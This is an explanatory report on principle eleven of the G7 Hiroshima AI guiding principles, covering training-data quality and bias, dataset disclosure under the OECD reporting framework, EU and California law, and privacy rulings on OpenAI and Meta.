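# Principle Eleven of the G7 Hiroshima Guiding Principles: Training Data, Personal Data and Intellectual Property

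## What principle eleven asks and how companies report on it

The Hiroshima AI Process is an effort by the Group of Seven (G7) to agree on how organisations should develop and use advanced AI. The G7 is a forum of large industrial democracies in which the European Union also takes part. Its leaders started the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, when Japan held the presidency. On 30 October that year they welcomed a list of eleven Guiding Principles and a longer Code of Conduct that turns each principle into an action. The eleventh principle covers the quality of the data that goes into a model and, at least in its heading, the personal information and protected works in that data.

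Training data is the text, images, code and other material from which a model learns. Developers collect much of it by scraping, which means copying material from websites automatically and in bulk. Models also memorise some training passages, which users can then extract nearly word for word. A model can therefore output a phone number or a page of a novel to a stranger years after training on it.

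Neither G7 document is binding. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" for organisations to follow while governments develop more lasting rules. It addresses organisations that develop the most advanced systems, including foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) and generative AI. These organisations may be companies, universities, charities or public bodies. The Guiding Principles cover a wider group, "all AI actors, when and as applicable". Neither document gives a test for when a system counts as advanced. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) say this was probably meant to leave room for later technology.

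They also explain how a non-binding text can still have effects. Companies may follow it because they expect regulation, contracts can refer to it, and a court may take it into account when deciding who is liable for harm. Japan has built the principles into its national AI guidelines for business. But Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the Code's lack of specificity limits its practical use, and principle eleven is a good example of this.

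### The wording

Principle eleven of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* is headed "Implement appropriate data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property". The G7 does not define "data input measures", but the phrase most naturally means whatever a developer does to choose, check, filter and document data before and during training. The two sentences after the heading contain three requests.

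The first is that organisations take "appropriate measures to manage data quality", in training data and data collection, in order to "mitigate against harmful biases". Harmful bias means systematic differences in how a model treats or describes groups of people, to their disadvantage. Data can be poor in many ways (out of date, full of duplicates, wrong), but on a literal reading the G7 wants data quality managed because of its effect on bias. A company that reports only that it removes spam and repeated pages from its dataset has described quality control but not how it addresses harmful bias.

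The principle next states, "Appropriate transparency of training datasets should also be supported". It does not specify who should support transparency, or the audience, format or level of detail. EU law is much firmer, since the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content on an official template (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

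The last request is to comply with "applicable legal frameworks". This adds no new duty, but it makes the content of principle eleven vary by country. The law on scraping a news site or a social network differs between G7 countries, so the same dataset may be legal in one country and illegal in another.

The heading of Principle Eleven mentions personal data and intellectual property, but the two sentences beneath it cover them only through a general reference to law. Action 11 of the Code, which has the same heading, gives more detail. There the G7 encourages organisations to adopt "appropriate safeguards, to respect rights related to privacy and intellectual property", and names copyright-protected content. It also lists possible measures, which are transparency, privacy-preserving training techniques, and testing and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) so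 that systems "do not divulge confidential or sensitive data". The list has no comparable measures for copyright, such as licensing content or respecting a website's opt-out.

In Action 11, the G7 *encourages* work on data quality and safeguards for rights, says that measures *could* include the listed techniques, and uses *should* only for obeying the law. A developer can therefore skip every listed technique and still reasonably claim to be within the wording, provided it has some other measure it considers appropriate.

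Other parts of the Code add a little detail. Under Action 1, developers should make datasets traceable. Under Action 3, they should publish reports that discuss harmful bias and threats to privacy. Action 6 extends security controls to datasets. A company may well report on principle eleven under one of those headings.

### What changed between draft and final text

Principle eleven was added late. When the G7 (2023) digital ministers met on 7 September, they listed ten candidate principles, which correspond closely to the first ten of the final list. None concerned input data, and the ministers said only that they would continue to consider copyright and data protection.

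Five weeks later, on 13 October, the European Commission opened a survey on a draft that included an eleventh principle. G7 ministers had agreed to put this draft, the *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, out for comment. Japan's Cabinet Office hosts the full text. The eleventh principle was headed "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits", and its wording was stronger than that of the final version.

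| | Draft, October 2023 | Final principle eleven | Action 11 of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Data input "controls and audits" | Data input "measures and protections" for personal data and intellectual property | Same as the principle |
| Data quality and bias | Absent | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Safeguards for personal data and intellectual property | Organisations "should commit" to them, particularly before and throughout training | In the heading only | Encouraged, with no mention of timing |
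| Data that could produce harmful model capabilities | Organisations "should commit" to safeguards | Absent | Absent |
| Transparency of training datasets | "should also be supported" | "should also be supported" | "transparency" is one measure among several that organisations "could" take |
| Compliance with law | "should comply" | "should comply" | "should also comply" |

The G7 dropped two parts of the draft outright, the word "audits" and the clause on data that could result in harmful capabilities. "Audits" had appeared only in the heading, and the draft didn't specify who would audit what. The clause would have covered, for instance, a decision to keep weapons-related material out of a training set. Under the Code, developers should test finished systems for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, but the dropped clause called for a check on the training data.

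The final text weakened the draft's safeguards for personal data and copyright. It changed "should commit" to "encouraged", dropped the reference to the period before and during training, and moved the safeguards from the principle to the Code. The principle kept the draft's sentence on dataset transparency unchanged, but the Code makes transparency optional and no longer specifies what should be transparent. The clause on data quality and bias is new.

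The G7 does not appear to have explained these changes publicly. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* says that a stakeholder survey informed the principles, but it does not explain the eleventh specifically. Several of the submissions are public, and they asked for conflicting changes. In *The SCL Cosigns Comments on G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the Society of Composers & Lyricists and other American songwriters' groups supported the draft but wanted it to add a right to consent, credit and compensation for creators. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, told the US government that the draft risked prejudging ongoing litigation over whether developers may train on protected works. SIIA (2023) wanted to replace it with a plain statement about complying with existing intellectual property law. The G7 adopted neither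 side's wording. The final texts do not mention consent or compensation, but they keep intellectual property in the heading and copyright in the Code.

In November 2023, after the final text was published, the software industry's lobby, BSA, called principle eleven "unnecessary" and asked the G7 to delete it in its *Comments on the Group of Seven Hiroshma Process International Guiding Principles* (2023). BSA argued that existing regulation already covers these issues and that developers should not have to disclose their datasets, which may be confidential. The first argument has force against the clause on legal compliance but is weaker against the other two, since in 2023 few laws required a developer to look for bias in a training set or to tell the public what was in it. Confidentiality is a real objection, but "appropriate" transparency already leaves room for trade secrets.

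The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2023) complained that the Commission had given the public one week to comment, and that a person harmed by an AI system could not use the principles to complain to a regulator or go to court. The principles still provide neither route, and have a reporting scheme instead.

### The reporting framework

In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 committed to developing a way to monitor the Code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) designed a public questionnaire, tested it that summer and launched it in February 2025. The fullest outside study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), on the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research organisations. According to the study, version 1 of the questionnaire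 had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk evaluation, security, governance and content authentication. Questions on data, privacy and intellectual property appear under broader headings rather than in sections of their own.

Developers and deployers of advanced AI may report only if they are based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This excludes organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

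The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the reporting rules. An organisation answers every question, attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and reports again at least every twelve months. The OECD secretariat checks that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but it does not assess the substance of the answers. It then publishes the report in full and lists the organisation, with its logo, on a dedicated page. The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

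An organisation can lose its listing on four grounds:

- it turns out not to come from an eligible jurisdiction;
- it lets more than a year pass without a new report;
- it ignores a request for supplementary information;
- it acts out of line with its own report, or gave information that it did not believe to be accurate.

Only the last ground concerns conduct. Since the secretariat does not verify companies' reports, a journalist, researcher, regulator or court would presumably have to reveal a breach. Even a bland report therefore has some value, because outsiders can judge the company's conduct against the practices it has put in writing.

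Participation figures measure different things. The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, its analysis from that September, covered 20 organisations, and the accompanying press release (OECD, 2025) named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports submitted by late November. The OECD now gives 25 as the total for the first round, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page presents all 25 as the basis of the September paper, although the paper's abstract gives 20. According to *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD staff post of November 2026, organisations submitted 31 reports in a new round under version 2.0 between June and September of that year. The totals for the two rounds can't be added to count participants, because reports are yearly and the same company may appear in both.

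Version 2.0 of the reporting form dates from 28 May 2026. OECD (2026) describes it as simpler, mainly for the benefit of small and medium-sized firms, with model developers, application developers and deployers separated so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text. More than 50 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had pledged to use the new form by the launch. Anthropic and Google, which both reported in the first round, were not on the list of pledges, though the list doesn't show who reported afterwards.

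### How much the reports tell a reader

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or avoided the framework. The survey is the weakest part because they recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation. Their reading of the reports is stronger evidence because anyone can repeat it.

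The reports are hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed that with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight wrote as developers, six as deployers, and the rest somewhere in between. A third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other pages, sometimes instead of answering, and those pages can change after the report is filed. A reader comparing how carefully two developers handle personal data in their training sets may find a policy statement from one and a set of links from the other.

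On privacy the study is specific. Companies tended to confirm that they had policies and gave little detail about them, such as how they obscure personal details in training data. Bogen and colleagues put part of the blame on the form, since many questions asked whether an organisation did something and never asked how. They also found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and that figures such as error rates were rare. Large developers under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms, and pointed to their own published documents instead. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon are donors to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since moved to Amazon Web Services. If that softened the findings, it is hard to see where.)

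There is still a decent case for the loose format. The 24 organisations included 18 large enterprises and three with fewer than ten employees, and ranged from makers of foundation models to telephone companies and consultants. A software firm whose customers supply the data has little to report about curating a training set. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. A rigid form would have drawn empty or misleading answers from such firms, or kept them away, and a voluntary scheme depends on participation. When University of Tokyo researchers suggested scoring the reports, the companies they interviewed objected.

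Bogen and colleagues take a middle position. They want guidance fitted to each role, a mix of structured and open questions, a set of minimum expectations, and a clear indication of which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. Version 2.0 has the first two in some form, which already lets OECD staff count answers across organisations. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a post of December 2026, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Staff can produce similar counts wherever the form has tick-boxes, but the counts rely on what companies say about themselves, and the secretariat still does not verify the answers.

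A company that operates in Europe may have done some of this work already. In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models. *Bridging frameworks*, the OECD post that presents the results, reports that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU regime covers. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly with it, or about 46% of all questions. Roughly another third of the questionnaire covers the same subjects as EU law without matching it well, and a fifth has no EU counterpart.

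CeSIA concludes that a firm can reuse its EU compliance evidence in a Hiroshima report, which seems right for a good part of the form. The mapping doesn't show that a firm can do the reverse, because it counts how many of the OECD's questions have an EU equivalent, not how many EU duties a completed report would satisfy. The percentages also describe the whole questionnaire, so the match on training data could be higher or lower than 46%. CeSIA distinguishes the Hiroshima framework from the EU rules as both voluntary and public. For training data, only the first difference holds, because the AI Act requires providers to publish a summary.

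## Checking training data for quality and bias, and disclosing its sources

To act on the G7's sentence about data quality, a developer needs to record where the data came from, measure it, filter it, test the trained model for harmful bias, and publish a description of the data. The order matters because a developer that filters before it measures can't tell afterwards whose writing it removed.

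### Recording and measuring the data

The record of where training data came from starts when the data is collected. The OECD's *Mapping Relevant Data Collection Mechanisms for AI Training* (2026) separates data that people and organisations supply directly, such as chatbot conversations and donated files, from data that a developer gets through third parties, by licence, from open datasets or by scraping. The main choice is how detailed to make the record. Recording the address, date and licence of every document takes more work than recording the name of each dataset, but it lets a developer find and remove one source later. If the record isn't detailed enough, the developer can't tell whether a particular website is in the data. This happens easily with a ready-made dataset, because the developer's own record may begin only when it downloads the dataset.

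*Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines 18 metrics with formulas. Ten describe the condition of the data: completeness, accuracy, precision, consistency, integrity, reliability, uniqueness, redundancy, timeliness and availability. The other eight are lineage, traceability, label quality, anonymity, confidentiality, coverage, measurement bias and representation bias.

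Most of the formulas are simple ratios. Coverage is the share of required categories that appear in the dataset. For anonymity, ETSI puts the risk of identifying someone at 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group of records that share the same identifying details. Representation bias is the rate of a favourable outcome in a protected group divided by the rate in a reference group, and a result below 0.8 is a common warning sign.

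ETSI tried ten of the metrics on simulated sensor readings from NASA jet engines and eight on an extract from the 1994 US census. The engine data scored 100% for completeness and accuracy but 75% for traceability, because the documentation left some units unclear. The 32,561 census records were 99.1% complete and included 24 duplicate pairs. About 10.9% of the women and 30.6% of the men earned more than $50,000, a women-to-men ratio of 0.36. Age, race, sex and country together could single out one person (k = 1). The census confidentiality score was 0% because nothing was masked or encrypted.

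Two of the census results show that a score can mean little on its own. Coverage was 100% because each of five race categories appeared in the data, but one record per category would have been enough to get that score. The ratio of 0.36 measures a gap in earnings, not how well the data represents women. Even if the records are accurate, a model trained on them could learn to predict low pay for women.

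Neither trial used the kind of text that language models learn from, which is the larger limitation for principle eleven. The formulas mostly require rows, columns and known correct values, which large collections of web pages don't have. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group behind the metrics has also built an open-source tool to score datasets. ETSI's own document is more cautious about automation. It calls quality assessment a "context-aware discipline" and recommends more work on test methods.

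Developers can measure text by counting words that refer to different groups, or by using a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) to estimate each document's language or dialect. These estimates can be rough. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to look for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English, in 12 open training corpora. Three native speakers then checked a sample from C4, a widely used collection of web text, and found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts that the classifier had rated most likely to be in it. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

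Duplicates are easier to find, and removing them also reduces memorisation, because models memorise repeated passages far more readily. Katherine Lee and colleagues showed in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about ten times less often. The developer has to decide whether to remove near-copies as well as exact ones, and how similar two passages must be to count as near-copies. A rule that removes too little leaves in boilerplate that the model recites and test questions that inflate its scores, while one that removes too much discards legitimate variants of a text. Deduplication doesn't stop a model from memorising a passage that appears only once.

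### How a filter can create bias

Web text is full of spam and abuse, so developers filter it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, describes a common sequence in which developers first identify the language of the text and remove duplicates, then filter the text with a model. In one such method, they train a small language model on Wikipedia and discard web pages to which it assigns low probability, so the remaining text resembles Wikipedia. According to the review, quality filters trained on such sources tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

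Bias can enter even earlier, when the data is filtered. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) describes a developer that wants only English text and drops every document whose confidence score for being English falls below a threshold. Non-standard English gets lower scores, so the filter removes it, and the resulting model handles it badly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dialect makes up 5% of a corpus of 100 million documents, and a filter keeps 60% of the dialect's documents and 80% of the rest. That leaves 3 million documents in the dialect and 76 million others, so the dialect's share falls to about 3.8%. A second filter with the same rates would reduce it to about 2.9%. Even if every remaining document passed a final quality check, the developer would see the loss only by comparing the dialect's share before and after each filter.

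C4's makers removed every page that contained a word from a block list, mostly sexual vocabulary. Deas and colleagues compared versions with and without the list. The list reduced the whole corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, about 8%, but reduced the documents classified as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, about 37%. Their share fell from 0.11% to 0.07%. In FineWeb-Edu, a corpus that keeps only highly educational pages, the share was 0.0009%. Errors by the classifier that labelled the documents make the absolute figures doubtful, but the comparison between the two versions of C4 is more reliable because the same classifier labelled both. Most of the 16 filters in the study were also more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language.

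Keeping more of the dialect would not alone solve the problem. The annotators judged that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to generate, although their agreement was low. Song lyrics and corporate social media posts are also a poor substitute for ordinary conversation.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the block list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged slightly fewer of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5%, compared with 5.7%) because it lacks vocabulary aimed at them. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged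 content in a sample of 500 sentences. This probably overstates the error rate in ordinary use, since the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The filters also let through private information and some hate speech, so a stricter threshold would not fix them.

Developers can also filter training data to limit a model's dangerous abilities. The G7 deleted a clause on this from its draft, but some developers do it anyway. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of 2025, describes filtering out pretraining data related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from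 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

### Testing the trained model

Does better data produce a less biased model? Two recent experiments give different answers, and the difference between them is useful.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a corpus of about 100 million words. Automated detectors marked 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. They deleted those sentences, trained a model on the rest, and measured how often it preferred a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart. Bias fell significantly, and language ability fell slightly. As a control, they deleted the same number of harmless sentences, which reduced language ability by the same amount but did not reduce bias as much.

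The control matters because more capable models tend to score as more biased on these tests. The correlation was 0.83 across nine small models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones, so damaging a model could make it appear fairer. When a larger model rewrote the toxic sentences politely, bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting brought in the larger model's own biases. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word clearly reduced bias. This made the corpus 59% larger, but duplicating as many random sentences had only a small effect.

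Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, started instead with models that other developers had already trained. Male terms made up about 72% of the gendered words in their dataset. Filtering out strong stereotypes and adding gender-swapped sentences, which were checked for grammar and sense, cut the imbalance by 63%. They then fine-tuned three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the edited text and, for comparison, on unaltered text. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, scored as follows.

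| Version of the model | Stereotyped sentences preferred (0.5 is neutral) | Bias on Reddit text (0 is neutral) | Gender skew, stereotypically male jobs (0 is neutral) | Gender skew, stereotypically female jobs (0 is neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.641 | −4.75 | 0.290 | 0.211 |
| Fine-tuned on unaltered text | 0.603 | −1.16 | 0.304 | 0.100 |
| Fine-tuned on rebalanced text | 0.625 | −1.55 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

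On the first two tests, the unaltered data did better than the rebalanced data, though both improved on the original model. Rebalancing helped only in sentences about stereotypically male jobs, and it left the skew for female jobs worse than the unaltered text did. Across all three models and the standard tests, Görge and colleagues found no consistent reduction in bias.

The researchers attribute this partly to scale. The fine-tuning set held 18.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words), a tiny amount compared with the models' earlier training data. Leaving stereotypes out of a small later dataset doesn't remove the ones a model has already learned. The researchers had also added sentences only for the under-represented gender, which did nothing to weaken stereotypes about women's jobs. Careful rebalancing was even harder for age and religion because few sentences still made sense after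 a swap. It reduced the imbalance by only 6% for age and 7% for religion.

The two studies suggest that work on training data does more good before the first round of training than after it. This conclusion is tentative because Trhlik and colleagues used very small models and only English tests, and they say promising methods need to be checked on larger models.

An AI system can be biased even if its training corpus is well chosen. Text without offensive words can still mention men twice as often as women, or accurately describe an unequal world. Developers also add guardrails, separate models that screen what users type and what the main model replies. On the same set of sentences flagged by filters, Stranisci and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard marked 68.3% of transgender mentions and 43.6% of cisgender mentions as unsafe or controversial. A product with such a guardrail could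 refuse to discuss some groups even if its main model was trained on balanced data.

A developer has to test the finished product as well as the model, and choose which groups and languages to test based on how the product will be used. Failures often show up as disagreement between tests, or stay hidden in an average because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Comparing the model with one trained on unaltered data is also worthwhile where the developer has the resources.

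### The dispute over disclosure

Publishing a description of training data lets outsiders check the earlier steps, but developers have been publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the areas where companies were most opaque. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators on data acquisition and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

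Two laws, the EU's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), now require companies to publish a description of their training data, regardless of what a company thinks "appropriate" transparency means. The description under the AI Act follows the European Commission's template.

| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians and released or substantially modified since January 2022 |
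| Sources | Names of large public datasets, plus the top 10% of scraped domains by volume (less for small firms) | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Amount of data | Broad size bands for each type of content | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Processing | Steps to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose |
| Rights and personal data | Whether the provider used licensed data or data from its users | Whether the data includes protected works or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
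| Start date | August 2025 for new models; August 2027 for older ones | January 2026 |
| Penalty | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission's powers began in August 2026 | None in the statute itself |

The EU's domain list is more useful for finding out whether a developer scraped a particular site, if the site is large enough to be listed. California's law requires more direct disclosure about data cleaning, the step where filters introduce bias. Neither law requires developers to disclose how much of each group's text their filters removed, or whether they checked for harmful bias.

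Developers object on three grounds. The first is trade secrets. xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing among other things that AB 2013 would force it to give up valuable secrets about its datasets. The argument has some force for the exact mixture of sources and the filter settings, which competitors could copy, but much less for the name of a well-known website. Both laws also allow broad ranges for quantities.

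Developers also fear that a list of sources will help people sue them. Rights holders reply that they can't license their work, or challenge its use, if they don't know that a developer copied it. Developers can reasonably expect disclosure to help people sue, but that is a weak argument for secrecy, especially if the copying was unlawful.

The security objection to disclosing sources is that an attacker who knows which sites a developer scrapes could plant false or malicious text there. A detailed crawling schedule would help such an attacker more than a retrospective summary would, and anyone can already guess that developers use Wikipedia and Common Crawl.

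Researchers have a practical reply to all three. Deas and colleagues could count what a block list removed only because both versions of C4 were public. Outsiders cannot repeat that work on a company's closed corpus. Wan also reports that companies seldom disclose enough about the overlap between training data and test questions, so outsiders are unsure how far a good score reflects memorised answers. A developer could meet much of this need without publishing the data, by giving vetted researchers access or releasing counts for each filter.

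### What the reporting framework asks about data

The questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* give companies a lot of discretion in how they answer. Version 1 asked in question 2d how an organisation promotes data quality and mitigates "risks of harmful bias". In question 3d, it asked whether the organisation provides information about the sources of its training data, "as appropriate", which a company could answer with a yes and a link.

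In question 7B, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* asks companies to describe their measures to ensure "data quality and fairness", and suggests examples such as dataset audits, filtering and fine-tuning on curated data. The examples should prompt more detailed answers, but a company can also just repeat them. The question no longer mentions harmful bias by name, and it doesn't ask what effect the measures had.

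In Question 18, model developers now tick boxes to show how they provide information about data sources. The options include public documentation, protected information sharing and regulatory reporting. A company can answer by ticking only the last two, without telling the public anything about its data. Readers can check this most quickly in the follow-up, 18.A, where developers provide links to any public information.

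A reader can judge an answer to 7B by whether it names a filter, the share of text it removed, the groups it affected and the result of a test on the trained model. An invented answer such as "We filter our data to promote fairness" contains none of these. The C4 figures show the kind of detail to look for. One block list removed 8% of all documents and 37% of those classified as African American Language. A company that reported a figure like the 37% would look worse than one that reported only a policy, which is a good reason for the OECD to ask every company for such figures.

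## Protecting personal data before, during and after training

A developer that scrapes the web will collect personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Principle eleven calls on developers to protect that data and comply with the law, but the detail comes from privacy regulators.

### What regulators require

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023) came out in June, four months before the principles. The regulators said that existing privacy law applied to generative AI. They expected developers to have legal authority for the personal information in their training, validation and test sets, particularly children's, and to collect only what they needed. They also expected developers to guard against attacks that extract training data, and to let people see, correct and erase information about themselves.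 Action 11 covers leaks, but it addresses legal authority for collecting the data only through its general reference to law.

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2026) discussed age checks, deepfakes, smart glasses and AI agents when they met in Paris in June 2026. Their communiqué has nothing specific on training data, so the 2023 statement is still more useful.

Sixteen regulators signed the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024), but only Canada's and the United Kingdom's are from G7 countries. The statement builds on one from August 2023, which said that privacy law in most countries covers personal data even when anyone can view it online. Both statements mainly address the websites that host the data, which should limit how many profiles an account can visit and block suspected bots.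 The 2024 statement adds that a platform can't make scraping lawful merely by allowing it in a contract. Companies that train on scraped data, or on their own users' posts, must also comply with privacy law.

The most detailed guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers questions from the Irish regulator about AI models.

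The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, but according to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain that data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. When regulators assess this likelihood, they should consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice can never be considered anonymous.

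The GDPR also requires a legal ground for using personal data. Developers can't ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent, so they usually rely on legitimate interests, which has a three-step test:

1. **Interest.** The developer needs a lawful, clearly stated and real purpose. The EDPB gives building a conversational assistant as an example.
2. **Necessity.** The use of personal data must serve that purpose, and no less intrusive way of achieving it may exist. A developer that could remove phone numbers without harming its model would struggle to justify keeping them.
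3. **Balance.** People's interests and rights must not override the developer's interest. Regulators consider whether people could reasonably expect the use, given the source of the data, its privacy settings and their relationship with the developer.

A developer can improve the balance with extra safeguards, but measures that the GDPR already requires don't count.

Processing sensitive data, such as information about health, is harder to justify. The EDPB did not analyse this in detail, but cited a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on datasets that mix sensitive and ordinary data. Under that ruling, if a company collects a dataset in bulk and can't separate the items when collecting them, it can't process any of the set if even one item is sensitive, unless a specific exception applies. Read literally, the ruling could prohibit processing almost any large dataset scraped from the web.

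If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the consequences depend on whether the model still contains personal data and on who uses it. If it does contain personal data and the same developer deploys it, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. Another company should check, before deploying the model, where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If the developer has since made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, although a regulator can still penalise the original collection. Developers therefore have a strong reason to show that their models don't leak personal data.

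### OpenAI in Italy and Meta in Germany

The Italian case began on 20 March 2023, when a fault in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The fault could also have exposed names, email addresses and partial payment card details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing data about people in Italy.

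The Garante suspended the ban in April on conditions set out in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had to explain its training to the public and let people object to it, including people who had never used ChatGPT. It also had to offer a way to correct false information or, where that was technically impossible, erase it. For training on users' data, it had to stop relying on its contract with them and choose either consent or legitimate interests as its legal basis, and it chose legitimate interests.

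OpenAI told the Garante that it trained on public web pages, licensed material and data from users and its own trainers. It said it excluded sites with large amounts of personal data, avoided the dark web and used Microsoft software to remove personal details during fine-tuning.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found, among other breaches, that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal ground for training before training began. The timing of OpenAI's privacy impact assessment also weakened its case, since the first draft dates from 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release.

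The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without ruling on that finding. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for cross-border activity. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that recognition. The court held that a pending case moves to the lead regulator unless a final decision already exists. It reasoned that otherwise nobody could tell which regulator was competent without first examining the breaches.

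Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, ends with the annulment. The law firm ADVANT Nctm presumes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the Irish regulator will now deal with the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape*, an article on the European Law Blog, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland can't, no regulator can. The same problem could arise with the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which a dozen European regulators are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. The court gave good reasons for having one regulator per case, but it didn't explain how Ireland acquired power over the earlier conduct. OpenAI still can't cite the ruling as approval of how it trained its models.

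A German court considered whether training was lawful, though only in urgent proceedings. Meta planned to train on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram, and a consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted Meta's interest in developing AI and saw no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it. In weighing the interests, it noted that search engines could already find the posts, that Meta would leave out identifiers such as users' names and email addresses, and that users could object before training began. It also took a narrower view of the ban on sensitive data, reasoning that when a user's post contains information about a third party, the ban applies only once that person asks for its removal.

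Meta's position was easier to defend than that of a developer that scrapes other companies' sites, because Meta could notify its users and offer them a form, while most people whose data a scraper collects never hear of it. Privacy International's *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* argues more broadly that developers trained their models without an adequate legal ground and can't uphold people's rights. Developers reply that useful models need huge amounts of text, that much of it was already public, and that they want to learn language rather than facts about individuals. This defends the initial collection better than what happens afterwards, since a person who objects after training may be too late.

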